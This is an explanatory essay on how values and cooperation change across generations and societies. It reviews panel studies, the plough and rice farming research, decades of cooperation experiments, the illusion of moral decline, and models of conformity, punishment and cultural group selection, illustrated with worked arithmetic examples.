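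Comparing countries can help separate the effects of age and cohort, because if ageing alone made people more conservative, the gap between young and old should be similar everywhere. Welzel's book *Freedom Rising* says instead that the gap appears when successive generations grow up in steadily improving conditions, and concludes that cohort matters more than age. Age may still matter somewhat. *How Can the Global Ageing Affect the Global Value System* also uses the World Values Survey, and finds that older people are more religious, more conservative and more disapproving of cheats and free-riders, even after controlling for cohort. But controlling for cohort requires an assumption about period effects, so neither result is decisive.

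### How rarely adults change their minds

Researchers can also interview the same people several times in a panel study. This shows whether adults change at all, though it does not fully separate ageing from period effects. The main difficulty is that people often give a different answer even when their views have not changed, perhaps because they misread the question or had just seen something upsetting on the news.

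Kiley and Vaisey dealt with this by using three interviews, two years apart. Suppose a woman answers "yes" in 2006 and "no" in 2008. If she has changed her mind for good, she should say "no" again in 2010. If one of her answers was only a temporary departure from her usual view, her 2010 answer is equally likely to match either of the earlier two. So they measured how much better the second answer predicts the third than the first answer does, using a number that is 0.5 if no change lasts and approaches 1 if every change does. For most of the 183 questions they examined, covering 2006 to 2014, it was between 0.5 and 0.6.

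One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary or mistaken, about 129 would be expected to keep their new answer in the third. 147 did, only 18 more than expected, or less than 1% of the sample.

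For 75 of the 183 questions, there was no evidence of lasting change. On most questions, the lasting change amounted to less than 1% of the sample, and it never exceeded 5%. The questions with the most change included confidence in banks and in the leadership of the executive branch. There was a financial crisis and a new president during this period, so people may have been applying the same standards to new circumstances.

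This stability has exceptions. On some questions, including political views and whether most people can be trusted, people aged 30 or under made lasting changes but older people showed no sign of doing so. On a few others, only people over 30 showed signs of lasting change. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to consider until later in life. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, perhaps because the subject was so prominent in those years.

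Kiley and Vaisey conclude that generational turnover explains more cultural change than persuasion does. A different statistical method, applied to more than 500 questions from the same survey, has since produced even stronger evidence that most views settle before adulthood. But Kiley and Vaisey's method could miss a shock that changed a whole population at once. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, their model absorbs the shift into a constant and doesn't count it as people updating their views.

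Four years is also a short time. If 1% of adults made a lasting change every two years, and different people changed each time, a fifth would have changed after forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panel studies that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers' habit of asking whether people change rather than how much. I suspect both sides are largely right, because few adults change in any given year but the changes can add up over a lifetime.

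### The plough and the persistence of values

If adults rarely change and children learn from their parents, a value might persist for centuries after the conditions that produced it have disappeared. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this idea on plough farming. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men in plough-farming societies tended to work in the fields while women worked at home. They hypothesised that people came to see this division as natural and taught it to their children, and that later generations kept teaching it long after most of them had stopped farming.

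The descendants of plough users do have less egalitarian attitudes about gender today, and fewer of the women among them have jobs, hold political office or run businesses.

This correlation could have arisen because societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore looked at climate and soil, which attitudes to women could not have affected. Some land suits crops for which the plough is especially useful, such as wheat. Using only the differences in plough use that the land could explain, they found the same pattern. This supports a causal link, provided the land did not also affect women's position in some other way.

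A study of the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States found that those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal beliefs about gender than others who grew up in the same country under the same laws. Families probably pass these beliefs on, although immigrant families can also differ in religion and education.

Views about gender can change even when differences between groups persist. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of another support equal roles, and a century later the figures are 70% and 90%. Both groups have changed enormously, but the 20-point gap remains. Comparing the groups only today would reveal the gap but not the change. Alesina and colleagues caution that their findings don't show that only history matters.

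### Do people's answers reveal their values?

All these surveys depend on people in different countries understanding a question in the same way. Translators can choose a word with the wrong overtones, and even a well-translated word can mean different things to different people. According to Welzel, more than half of respondents worldwide accept "people obey their rulers" as part of what democracy means, so someone who says they support democracy may be endorsing obedience. A mistranslation repeated in every wave distorts each one in roughly the same way, so it is a bigger problem for comparing two countries than for tracking one over time.

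People also like to give respectable answers. In the Greek survey, 92% said that they always or usually vote, but official turnout in the national elections of June 2023 was 53%. diaNEOsis notes that errors in the voter rolls could not explain such a large gap. This bias can also distort trends, because what counts as respectable changes. As tolerance of homosexuality becomes the norm in a country, people who privately disapprove may stop saying so in surveys, which would then overstate how much values have changed.

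One remedy is to look at what people do. The plough study, for example, counts women in paid work as well as asking about attitudes. Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago used Chinese census records in research summarised in *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* (2026). Rice farming traditionally required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, while wheat farmers could manage more independently. Talhelm therefore expects people in the old rice regions to have stayed more attached to family and group. They are indeed less likely to live alone and more likely to live in large households with several generations. The link between rice and these living arrangements has grown stronger since the 1980s, even as farming has shrunk to a small part of the economy.

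Behaviour is hard to interpret too, because a family with three generations under one roof may be honouring the grandparents or saving on rent.

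## Has people's willingness to cooperate changed?

American students who played cooperation games with strangers in the 2010s were probably a little more cooperative than students in the 1950s. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 experiments from 1956 to 2017, in which 63,342 people played a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. The cooperation rate was the share of players who cooperated or, where players could give any amount, the share of their money that they gave. After adjustment for differences between the experiments, this rate reportedly rose from 0.38 in 1956 to 0.46 in 2017 (Walters, 2022, *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*).

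### Sixty years of similar games

Games have an advantage over surveys for comparing generations, because two generations can play by the same rules even if they disagree about what counts as being helpful. Psychologists have used highly standardised social dilemmas since the mid-1950s, according to *The Cooperation Databank*, which describes the archive that supplied the experiments. Later experiments included more public goods games and fewer men, among other changes, so Yuan's team adjusted for the type of game, the share of men, group size and several other features.

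A rise of eight percentage points in 61 years is about 0.13 points a year, which is small compared with other influences on cooperation. In the supplement to *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States*, the year of an experiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in cooperation rates. Rates were much higher in experiments where players could talk to one another, and the difference equaled roughly a century of the trend (0.54 against 0.005 a year, in the units of the statistical model).

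The rise may also have stopped around the turn of the century, though the researchers saw no good evidence that the trend curved. When they let the trend's slope change in 1999, cooperation rose from 1968 to 1999 and then showed no significant change up to 2013. When they let the slope change at more points, no single period showed a reliable change.

Nearly all the samples (626 of 660) were of college students, and a much larger share of young Americans went to college in 2017 than in 1956. If the kinds of students who began attending in those years were more cooperative than the kinds who already did, average cooperation in the samples would have risen even if upbringing had not made anyone more cooperative.

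The causes are unclear. Cooperation rose alongside wealth, inequality, city living and the share of people who live alone. Paul Van Lange, one of the researchers, suggested to reporters that people in large, anonymous societies may gradually learn to cooperate with strangers as they once did only with friends. But average income rose so steadily that its correlation with the calendar year was 0.98, and almost anything else that rose steadily over those decades would also seem to explain the rise in cooperation. When the researchers removed the long-run trend from each series, none of the ten social indicators they tested moved together with cooperation. This test was crude because it reduced 660 estimates to 62 yearly averages, so it could have missed a real effect.

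Cooperation also seems to have risen in China. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 254 studies of young adults from 1999 to 2019 and found a larger rise than the American one in a third of the time. According to *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China* (Liu, Spadaro and colleagues, 2026), the rate rose from about 44% to 53%. But the same paper also looked separately at prisoner's dilemmas that strangers played only once, and there the Chinese rate was 44% around 2010 and 41% around 2020. The rise may therefore depend on which games researchers count.

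### The belief in moral decline

Most people, however, think morality is declining. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) analyzed 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morality was changing. On 84% of the questions, a majority said it was getting worse. Americans were about as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019, and surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

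If they were right, Americans in each decade should have described the people around them as worse than Americans did a decade earlier. To test this, Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with 4.5 million respondents in all. Pollsters asked, for instance, whether respondents had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

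That number is less decisive than it sounds, because individual answers vary so much that even a sizeable change in the average explains little of the variation. If the share answering "yes" to a question fell steadily from 55% to 45%, the year would still explain only about 0.3% of the variation. The surveys are therefore strong evidence against a collapse in everyday decency, but weaker evidence against a slow decline of a few points.

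Liu and colleagues compared belief and behaviour more directly. They asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese to guess what share of people would have cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma in various years, and offered rewards for accuracy. For the United States, they set the guesses beside the average rates in published experiments from around each year:

| Year | Americans who cooperated | Americans' average guess |
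|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 51% | 53% |
| 1980 | 57% | 49% |
| 2000 | 52% | 45% |
| 2020 | 53% | 40% |

The measured rates show hardly any trend. They come only from games played once, so they may not match the larger set of experiments above. Americans guessed about right for 1960 but 13 points too low for 2020. Chinese participants guessed that cooperation had fallen even more steeply, from 60% in 1960 to 36% in 2020.

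Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to produce this belief. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look grim, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If so, people should not see the same decline in their friends and relatives, whom they mostly see behaving well. In one of their experiments, participants said that the people they knew had become kinder and more honest between 2005 and 2020, but that people in general had become less so.

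If the two biases explain the perceived decline, people should also see no decline in years they can't remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked participants about five points in time, from 40 years before their birth to the present. Participants thought morality had been steady in the decades before they were born and had fallen ever since. Liu and colleagues found the same in China and the United States. A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old therefore put the start of the decline 40 years apart, and they are very unlikely to both be right. The two biases could produce this pattern, but Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that they haven't shown that the biases caused it.

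### How can trust fall while cooperation doesn't?

Between 1976 and 2017, Americans became less likely to say that most people can be trusted. The correlation between this measure of trust and the year was −0.76, according to the supplement to *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States*. At first sight, this contradicts both the results of the games and the finding that descriptions of current behaviour have been stable.

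Part of the conflict is only statistical, because the figure of −0.76 describes yearly averages, which leave out most of the differences between individuals. A national average can fall in nearly every survey even when the year explains almost none of the variation in individual answers.

The questions also concern different people. Someone asked about "most people" may picture criminals, politicians or supporters of the other party, while a student in an experiment usually plays with someone from the same campus. That student may distrust most people and still expect a fellow student to play fair.

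Trust is also a belief, and it can be wrong. If 53% of players cooperate while people guess 40%, trust is 13 points too low, and it could fall further without anyone behaving worse. A trust survey would show that decline, but a cooperation game might not. However, people who expect to be cheated are less likely to cooperate, so if trust keeps falling, cooperation should eventually fall too unless something else makes up for it.

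### Why do some societies cooperate more than others?

Sixty years is a short time for culture to change, so some researchers compare societies with different histories instead. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people in small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers play money-sharing games. They reported in 2010 that people shared more equally with strangers if their community bought more of its food in markets, or if they followed a world religion such as Christianity or Islam. Markets work better when strangers treat one another fairly, and belief in a god who watches everyone may discourage cheating when nobody else is looking.

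In a 2019 paper, Jonathan Schulz and colleagues argue that the medieval Western Church's ban on marriage between cousins gradually broke up large clans and left people more dependent on outsiders. They found that populations that spent longer under the Church tend to have looser family ties today and to be more trusting and fair towards strangers.

These comparisons show that people don't all have the same fixed attitude to strangers. They are much less useful for predicting what will happen when one society changes. Markets might make people fairer, but fair people might also find it easier to set up markets, or good roads and courts might encourage both. In the evidence about the Church, the proposed cause came centuries before the behaviour, so today's attitudes can't have produced it. But regions the Church reached early may have differed from others in ways that also affected trust.

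Comparing villages at a single point in time also doesn't show how quickly a market changes sharing, or whether it does at all. Suppose people share 30% of their money in a village that buys a fifth of its food, and 45% in a village that buys four-fifths. If the first village got a market, sharing there might rise to 45% within a year, or it might take two generations. The difference between the villages might also come from an old religious dispute, in which case the new market would change nothing.

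The differences between countries may also be smaller than the work in small-scale societies suggests. In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues used 1,506 studies of cooperation between strangers to test 17 hypotheses about such differences, including effects of religion, trust and the rule of law. They found little variation across 70 societies. But published experiments often rely on students, who may differ less between countries than farmers do.

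*Homo cooperans* (2026) avoids that problem with samples that represent the general population. Its 101,123 participants, in 125 countries, played a two-person game for real money, and about two-thirds cooperated. Their choices depended on what they expected of the other player, whether they thought people ought to cooperate, and their own preferences. The strength of these influences varied between countries in line with differences in history and culture. Two countries could therefore have the same cooperation rate for different reasons, and a change in expectations might affect one much more than the other.

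The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, show how groups can stay different even though people keep moving between them. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) describes research in which anthropologists followed Hadza adults from camp to camp and had them play public goods games. Some camps still gave more than others after their members had changed. The best predictor of a person's contribution was what others in the current camp gave, while what that person had given in an earlier camp did not predict it well. A generous camp can apparently make newcomers generous, at least while they live there.

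### Can upbringing make people more cooperative?

The Hadza study still can't fully separate the effect of a camp from people's reasons for joining it. Researchers can separate the two in experiments by randomly assigning people to different surroundings.

Fabian Kosse and colleagues tested a mentoring programme for primary-school children in Germany. They gave some children a mentor and compared them with a control group that had none. The mentored children became more prosocial, meaning readier to help, share and trust. Schroeder and colleagues note that the difference was still there two years later, when the children were entering adolescence. The mentored children probably became more prosocial because they spent more time in close contact with other people and became attached to a kind adult. In another trial, some children won a preschool place by chance. Several years later, they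 preferred more equal divisions than the children who had not won one.

Two years is long enough to rule out a passing good mood, but it doesn't show that the mentored children will still be more cooperative at forty, because the control group could catch up.

Schroeder and colleagues tested how quickly children adapt to new surroundings. The 99 participants, aged nine to eleven and from the Boston area, took part online at home in a single session of under an hour. Each child first divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child from their own neighbourhood. The researchers then showed them one of two slideshows, chosen at random, about an unfamiliar "Neighborhood X". Residents in one version picked up litter, returned dropped money and waited their turn, while in the other the same actors littered, pocketed the money and pushed in. Afterwards, each child divided another 13 quarters with a child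 from Neighborhood X.

Children who had seen the unpleasant version typically gave 5 quarters, compared with 6 among those who had seen the pleasant one. The difference is small, but nothing in the slideshow was about sharing money with another child. The children had also drawn conclusions about behaviour they had not seen, such as whether residents would recycle. They seem to have formed a general impression of the place and acted on it.

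The slideshow changed how the children treated people from Neighborhood X, but the effect did not extend beyond that group. At the end of the session, the children could help the researchers with a dull code-writing task. How much they helped had no clear link to the version they had seen, but it did depend on how kind they thought their own neighbours were. The slideshow also did not change their opinions about whether littering and stealing were acceptable.

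Other possible explanations are that the children wanted to punish a neighbourhood that behaved badly, or saw its residents as outsiders. Most of the children also came from comfortable homes, and 72 of the 99 gave at least 6 quarters before they saw any slides. They could give little more without giving away over half, which may be why the pleasant neighbourhood had no visible effect.

It may also be easier to make children less generous than to make them more generous. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which children cooperated less when others cooperated less, but only teenagers and adults also readily cooperated more when others cooperated more. If that holds generally, a bad neighbourhood could undo a child's good habits faster than a good one could create them. The mentored children did improve, but they had a long relationship with a real person rather than a few minutes of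 looking at photographs.

### Have dispositions changed, or expectations of others?

The same rise in cooperation could happen because people care more about others or because they expect others to cooperate more. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of cooperating if she is certain her partner will defect and a 60% chance if she is certain he will cooperate, and that her chance rises linearly in between. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *e*, her own chance of cooperating is 0.3 + 0.3*e*.

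| | Her expectation (*e*) | Her chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 45% |
| She becomes more suspicious | 40% | 42% |
| She is as suspicious, but readier to cooperate whatever he does | 40% | 45% |

In the last row, the formula has become 0.33 + 0.3*e*. Her expectations have fallen and her disposition has improved, but someone who saw only the first and last rates would conclude that nothing had changed.

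This may be what happened in the United States. If players became more suspicious of their partners as trust in people generally fell, then a steady or rising cooperation rate implies that they also became readier to cooperate. But players in the experiments may not have become more suspicious, in which case their readiness to cooperate need not have changed. The guesses that Liu and colleagues collected can't settle this, because they record what people now believe about 1960, not what players in 1960 expected of their partners.

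Within a single experiment, researchers can separate changes in willingness to cooperate from changes in expectations by asking players how much they would give if the others gave nothing, half or everything. A player who only comes to expect less from the others has no reason to change this plan. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) used such plans in a repeated game. Many people who began by matching others' contributions ended up giving nothing, regardless of what the others gave, and hardly anyone moved the other way. Expectations therefore don't explain the whole decline in cooperation in such games.

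A decline of this sort can last for years. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed people with group loans in Sierra Leone for five years. If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Cooperation still fell over time, and the researchers attribute much of the long-term fall to departures from rational behaviour that changed over time. Groups often cooperate less the longer they stay together, and each new group can start afresh, so this decline isn't evidence that values in Sierra Leone changed.

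People differ in how cooperative they are, and some of these differences last. Reigstad and colleagues found about as much stability over time among Americans as among the Norwegians they tested twice. But the participants mostly stayed in the same society between tests. When the Hadza changed companions, their contributions changed too. Stable surroundings may therefore explain part of what looks like a stable disposition, as Schroeder and colleagues also suspect.

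The evidence suggests that cooperation changes easily when people's setting changes, but only slowly across generations. A chance to talk or new neighbours can shift it within a day, mostly by changing what people expect of one another. Lasting changes in disposition are harder to demonstrate. The mentoring trial is the best evidence for such a change. The American trend is consistent with one but could be explained without it.

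If low expectations reduce cooperation, correcting them could increase it without changing anyone's values. *Homo cooperans* reports that people around the world underestimate one another. Under the first formula above, raising people's expectations from 40%, which is what Americans guessed for 2020, to the measured 53% would raise cooperation by about four percentage points. The formula is invented, and a real population might respond less, but four points is half the rise in cooperation across 61 years of American experiments.

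## How do values and cooperation spread through a population?

Hadza adults tend to give about as much as the other people in their current camp, so people can pick up either generosity or selfishness from their neighbours. Which one spreads depends on whom people copy, what happens to those who break the rules, and how groups with different rules fare against one another.

### Copying the successful

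People often copy whoever seems to be doing well. A farmer who sees his neighbour's field yield twice as much as his own will ask what seed the neighbour used. Copying successful people is usually sensible, but in a social dilemma the people who don't contribute do best.

Imagine a large village whose people keep forming random groups of five to play the public goods game, with one unit each and a multiplier of 3. Free-riders, who keep their unit, earn 0.4 more on average than contributors. After each round, everyone looks at one other villager, chosen at random. If that villager's habit pays better than their own, they may switch to it, and the bigger the difference in earnings, the likelier they are to switch. Let *p* be the share of villagers who cooperate, *C* and *F* the average earnings of cooperators and free-riders, and *b* a number for how readily people copy success. The share of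 cooperators then changes each round by:

Δ*p* = *b* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*C* − *F*)

The middle term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that a villager is a cooperator who happens to look at a free-rider. It is largest when the village is evenly split, because that is when people most often meet someone who behaves differently. Since *C* − *F* is −0.4, the share of cooperators can only fall. With *b* at 0.5 and 80% cooperators at the start, this happens:

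| Rounds played | Cooperators | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 36% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6% | 1.1 |

Every villager copied a habit that paid better, and together they lost more than half their income.

But success can mean more than money. If villagers admire generous people and would rather be like them than like a rich miser, *C* should include that prestige. If the prestige is worth more than 0.4, the equation changes sign and cooperation spreads.

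### Copying the majority

When people can't tell which behavior works best, they tend to do what most others do. Suppose a newcomer to a village watches three people at random and copies the majority. If 70% of villagers cooperate, the chance that the newcomer will cooperate is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. If only 30% cooperate, the chance is about 22%. A newcomer who copied one person at random would cooperate 70% or 30% of the time, which on average would leave the share of cooperators unchanged.

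Researchers call this exaggerated tendency to follow the majority "conformity". It makes members of a village more alike and different villages less alike. Because of it, someone who moves from a selfish village to a generous one soon behaves like their new neighbours. But conformity preserves bad habits as well as good ones. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, mention smoking, littering and delinquency as behaviours that can persist because they are common.

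### Learning from parents and institutions

Children are unusually faithful copiers. When an adult shows them how to get a reward out of a box, they imitate even the steps that obviously do nothing, while chimpanzees tend to skip them. Copying this faithfully lets people pass on customs whose purpose they don't understand. Preschool children also prefer to learn from people who share their accent, which helps keep customs within local groups.

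Teaching by parents preserves a value but doesn't spread it on its own. Suppose children always learn a value if both parents hold it, half the time if only one does, and never if neither does. If 40% of adults hold the value and couples form at random, 40% of the children will hold it too. The share changes only if people who hold the value have more children or are better at passing it on.

Schools, churches, armies, broadcasters and, more recently, chatbots can reach many children whose parents disagree with them. If a school system instils a value in one in ten of the children who would not otherwise hold it, the share of children who hold it rises from 40% to 46% in one generation and to about 65% in five.

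The way an institution words a rule also affects whether people follow it. In research that Andrighetto and colleagues review, people were more likely to comply when told what they must do than when told what most people consider good behaviour. The wording mattered most when the norm was weak.

### How punishment creates two stable outcomes

Punishment can stop cooperation from declining, but only if enough people already cooperate. Suppose every contributor in the village now fines each free-rider in their group 0.25 units and pays 0.05 units to impose each fine. As the number of contributors rises, free-riders expect to lose more to fines, while contributors spend less on punishment because there are fewer people to fine.

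| Share who cooperate | Free-rider's gain from keeping the unit | Free-rider's average fines | Contributor's average spending on fines | Free-rider's overall advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.36 |

The imitation equation is the same as before, but whether cooperation spreads now depends on the share of cooperators at the start. If it is above 50%, cooperators earn more, so people copy them until everyone cooperates. If it is below 50%, free-riders earn more and cooperation dies out. Two villages with identical people and rules can end up with opposite customs because one began with 60% cooperators and the other with 40%.

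Punishment may still decline, because a villager who contributes but never fines anyone saves the cost of fining others, and other villagers may copy that. But the saving is only 0.04 a round when 80% cooperate and disappears when everybody does, so the pressure against punishing weakens as cooperation spreads.

Reputation works in much the same way. If contributors refuse to trade with known free-riders, a free-rider loses more business as contributors become more common. No one has to spend money to fine free-riders, but people do have to tell each other who the free-riders are.

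Neither mechanism favours cooperation in particular. Rewards and punishment can stabilise any behaviour in a group, as Smith (2020) explains in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*. In *Too late* (2012), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of restaurant tips, which are close to compulsory in the United States and would seem strange in Japan. People can also damage their reputation by eating a forbidden food. When Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran public goods games in 16 societies, players in some of them fined the most generous contributors as well as the least generous, and cooperation there stayed low.

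Punishment and reputation can explain why a custom lasts, but not why so many lasting customs are useful to the group. Competition between groups is one possible explanation.

### The Price equation

Cooperators can become less common within every group and still become more common overall if groups with many cooperators grow faster. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 80% of A and 20% of B cooperate, so the overall share is 50%. Over the next generation, the share falls by 5 percentage points in both groups, to 75% and 15%, but A grows to 150 people while B shrinks to 50. The overall share of cooperators therefore rises to 60%.

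In the next generation, 75% of the 150 members of one group and 15% of the 50 members of the other are cooperators, which makes 120 out of 200, or 60%. If the groups had stayed the same size, the share would have fallen to 45%.

The geneticist George Price published a general equation for such cases in the early 1970s. In words, the change in a population's average is the effect of some groups supplying more people than others, plus the average change inside the groups, counting each group by how many people it supplies. For groups that start at the same size, the symbols are:

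Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *Z* is the overall share of cooperators and *z* is the share in a particular group. The number *w* is how many people the group supplies for each present member, divided by the average for all groups, so it is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. E means the average over the groups. Cov, the covariance, measures how far *w* and *z* rise together. To find it, take each group's distance from the average on both measures, multiply the two distances, and average the results:

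- **Between groups:** A is 0.5 above the average in *w* and 0.3 above it in *z*, and B is equally far below on both. Both products are 0.15, so the covariance is +0.15.
- **Within groups:** the average of 1.5 × (−0.05) and 0.5 × (−0.05) is −0.05.

The total is +0.10, the rise from 50% to 60%.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population, regardless of why A grew. A's members may have had more children, taken B's land, attracted migrants from B or persuaded B's people to join.

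### What must keep the groups different?

The rise doesn't last if nothing else changes. Suppose A keeps growing three times as fast as B, and cooperation keeps falling by 5 points a generation in each group until it reaches zero:

| Generation | Share of people in A | Cooperators in A | Cooperators in B | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 15% | 60% |
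| 2 | 90% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| 3 | 96% | 65% | 5% | 63% |
| 4 | 99% | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| 5 | over 99% | 55% | 0% | 55% |

By the fourth generation, almost everyone belongs to A, so A's advantage over the other group can no longer offset the decline in cooperation within A, and the overall share of cooperators falls. Migration would end the rise sooner. If the two groups mixed completely after the first generation, both would have 60% cooperators, neither would have an advantage, and the overall share would fall to 55% in the next generation.

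For cooperation to keep rising, something has to renew the differences between groups or stop cooperation from declining within them. Large groups may split into daughter groups that develop different customs. Conformity can lead migrants to adopt local customs. Accents, dress and religious rituals mark who belongs, so people know whom to copy. Complicated institutions, such as court systems, are also hard for outsiders to imitate because they are of little use to a person who adopts them alone.

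Punishment has the largest effect, at least in the arithmetic. In the village with fines, a group that starts above 50% cooperation reaches full cooperation, and one that starts below 50% ends with none. Cooperation no longer declines inside the cooperative group, so competition between groups only has to determine which kind of group spreads. Henrich emphasises this case because he thinks critics of group selection overlook it.

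Researchers measure differences between groups with *F*ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. For A and B at the start, it is 0.36. It would be 0 if both groups had the same share of cooperators, and 1 if one group had only cooperators and the other had none. The Price equation implies that cooperation spreads only if the boost cooperators give to their group's growth, divided by what they lose within the group, exceeds (1 − *F*ST)/*F*ST. This threshold is about 1.8 for A and B, but it would be 99 if *F*ST were 0.01.

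Measured this way, cultural differences between neighbouring peoples are roughly ten times as large as genetic ones. This is the main reason biologists who doubt that competition between groups spreads genes for self-sacrifice can still accept that it spreads customs.

### The case for cultural group selection

Norms can spread because the groups that hold them grow, win conflicts, attract members or are imitated. This process is called cultural group selection. In 2016, the biologist Peter Richerson and colleagues argued that it is an important part of why large numbers of unrelated people cooperate. They reasoned that groups differ in their customs, that people pass these customs on, and that the customs affect which groups succeed.

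War is one example of cooperation. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, raid neighbouring peoples for cattle without any central authority to organise them. An average raid involves 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives. The Turkana condemn cowardice on raids. They also condemn theft from other Turkana, even when the thief's own neighbours would share the loot.

Groups can also compete without violence. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms overtook them after building research laboratories. British and American organisations later copied the German system. In the 20th century, some Protestant churches in the United States grew at the expense of others mainly because their members had more children, not because they made more converts.

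Customs can spread very slowly through the destruction and breakup of groups. Joseph Soltis and colleagues used records of how often this happened in Papua New Guinea to estimate that a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups by this route alone. Customs can spread much faster when people imitate successful neighbours or move to join them.

### Pinker's objections and the replies

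The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that the idea of group selection adds almost nothing to ordinary history (*The False Allure of Group Selection*, 2012). In his account of natural selection, things copy themselves with random errors, and the errors that help with copying accumulate over many generations. Rome became powerful by growing, not by producing many slightly different copies of itself that outnumbered the offspring of other empires. Its leaders also designed their institutions on purpose, whereas the changes in natural selection start as random errors.

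Henrich replies that models of cultural evolution have never needed exact copies or blind errors. In an influential 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Richerson, 19 of the 38 models cover continuously varying traits and allow any amount of copying error. Some early models also include people who work out improvements for themselves. Prosocial World's *Multilevel selection is a productive theoretical framework* responds to the criticism about history by citing research on the origins of monogamy, religion and complex societies.

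The replies seem right about the mathematics, though one can still prefer to call the result history. The Price equation applies to A and B whether or not A has daughter groups, and whether or not a clever chief invented A's customs.

Pinker has a stronger objection to the claim that competition between groups made people naturally self-sacrificing. A gene that led its carriers to die for unrelated people would tend to disappear, however much the group gained. If people had evolved to sacrifice themselves for their group, he argues, they should do so spontaneously, as bees do. Armies have instead relied on conscription, indoctrination and the threat of execution for desertion. He also cites research describing how the Turkana shame and physically punish men who shirk on raids.

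Both sides can cite the Turkana because each is partly explaining something different. Pinker is right that men who fight only under threat of a beating are poor evidence for inborn heroism. But the rule that cowards deserve a beating is itself a custom, and a people with that custom may defeat a people without it. Pinker accepts that a group that successfully coerced its members into suicide attacks might expand. That concession is more relevant than the dispute about genes to whether learned values spread through competition.

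Researchers also disagree about whether human generosity needs such an explanation at all. Pinker argues that people evolved among neighbours they would probably meet again, so they are kind to strangers in experiments out of a habit that used to benefit them. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) likewise say it is hard to see any obvious anomaly in human cooperation once researchers account for people's intelligence, language and culture. Henrich objects that, if generosity were such a habit, people who live in small communities where everyone knows everyone should be the most generous in these experiments. But in the money-sharing games he and his colleagues ran in small-scale societies, people in larger communities with more trade shared more.

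Even so, it is hard to show that competition between groups caused any particular custom to spread. If group A had more cooperators but grew only because it had better soil, the Price equation would give the same +0.15. *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account* (Barclay and Krupp, 2016) accepts that Richerson and colleagues have made cultural group selection plausible, but says they have not shown that it was the leading cause of any trait. Richerson's team had already acknowledged that no large body of research has yet measured how strong the process is. Their response to 27 commentaries, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* (2016), reports that most commentators agreed that it played some role in human evolution.

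### A model of how people came to follow norms

Kido and Takezawa simulated how people might have evolved to care about norms even when following them requires sacrifice. Their simulated people live in 500 groups of 16 and repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a joint project and whether to punish those who don't. Each person weighs their own earnings, what counts as good under the group's moral code, and what the others are doing.

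Two inherited numbers between 0 and 1 set these weights, one for sensitivity to the moral code and one for conformity. The weight on earnings is (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − conformity), so someone with 0.3 for both gives earnings a weight of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

At the end of each generation, groups with more cooperation are more likely to survive and multiply. Within the surviving groups, individuals who earned more leave more offspring. Half of each group's members then move to other groups at random. Selection among individuals always works against caring about norms, so this trait can spread only if it helps groups enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

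When everyone started out almost entirely selfish, cooperation evolved only if the moral code placed enough value on punishing free-riders relative to the value it placed on cooperating. When the code placed the highest possible value on cooperation and half as much on punishment, only about 3% of people ended up cooperating. Kido and Takezawa suggest that people who internalized such a code kept contributing while free-riders exploited them.

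The results changed when people started out as moderate conformists, with an average conformity of 0.3. More than 70% now cooperated under the same moral code, and about 60% did even under a code that praised nothing. Starting there is reasonable because copying the majority also helps people find food or avoid danger, and probably evolved for such purposes.

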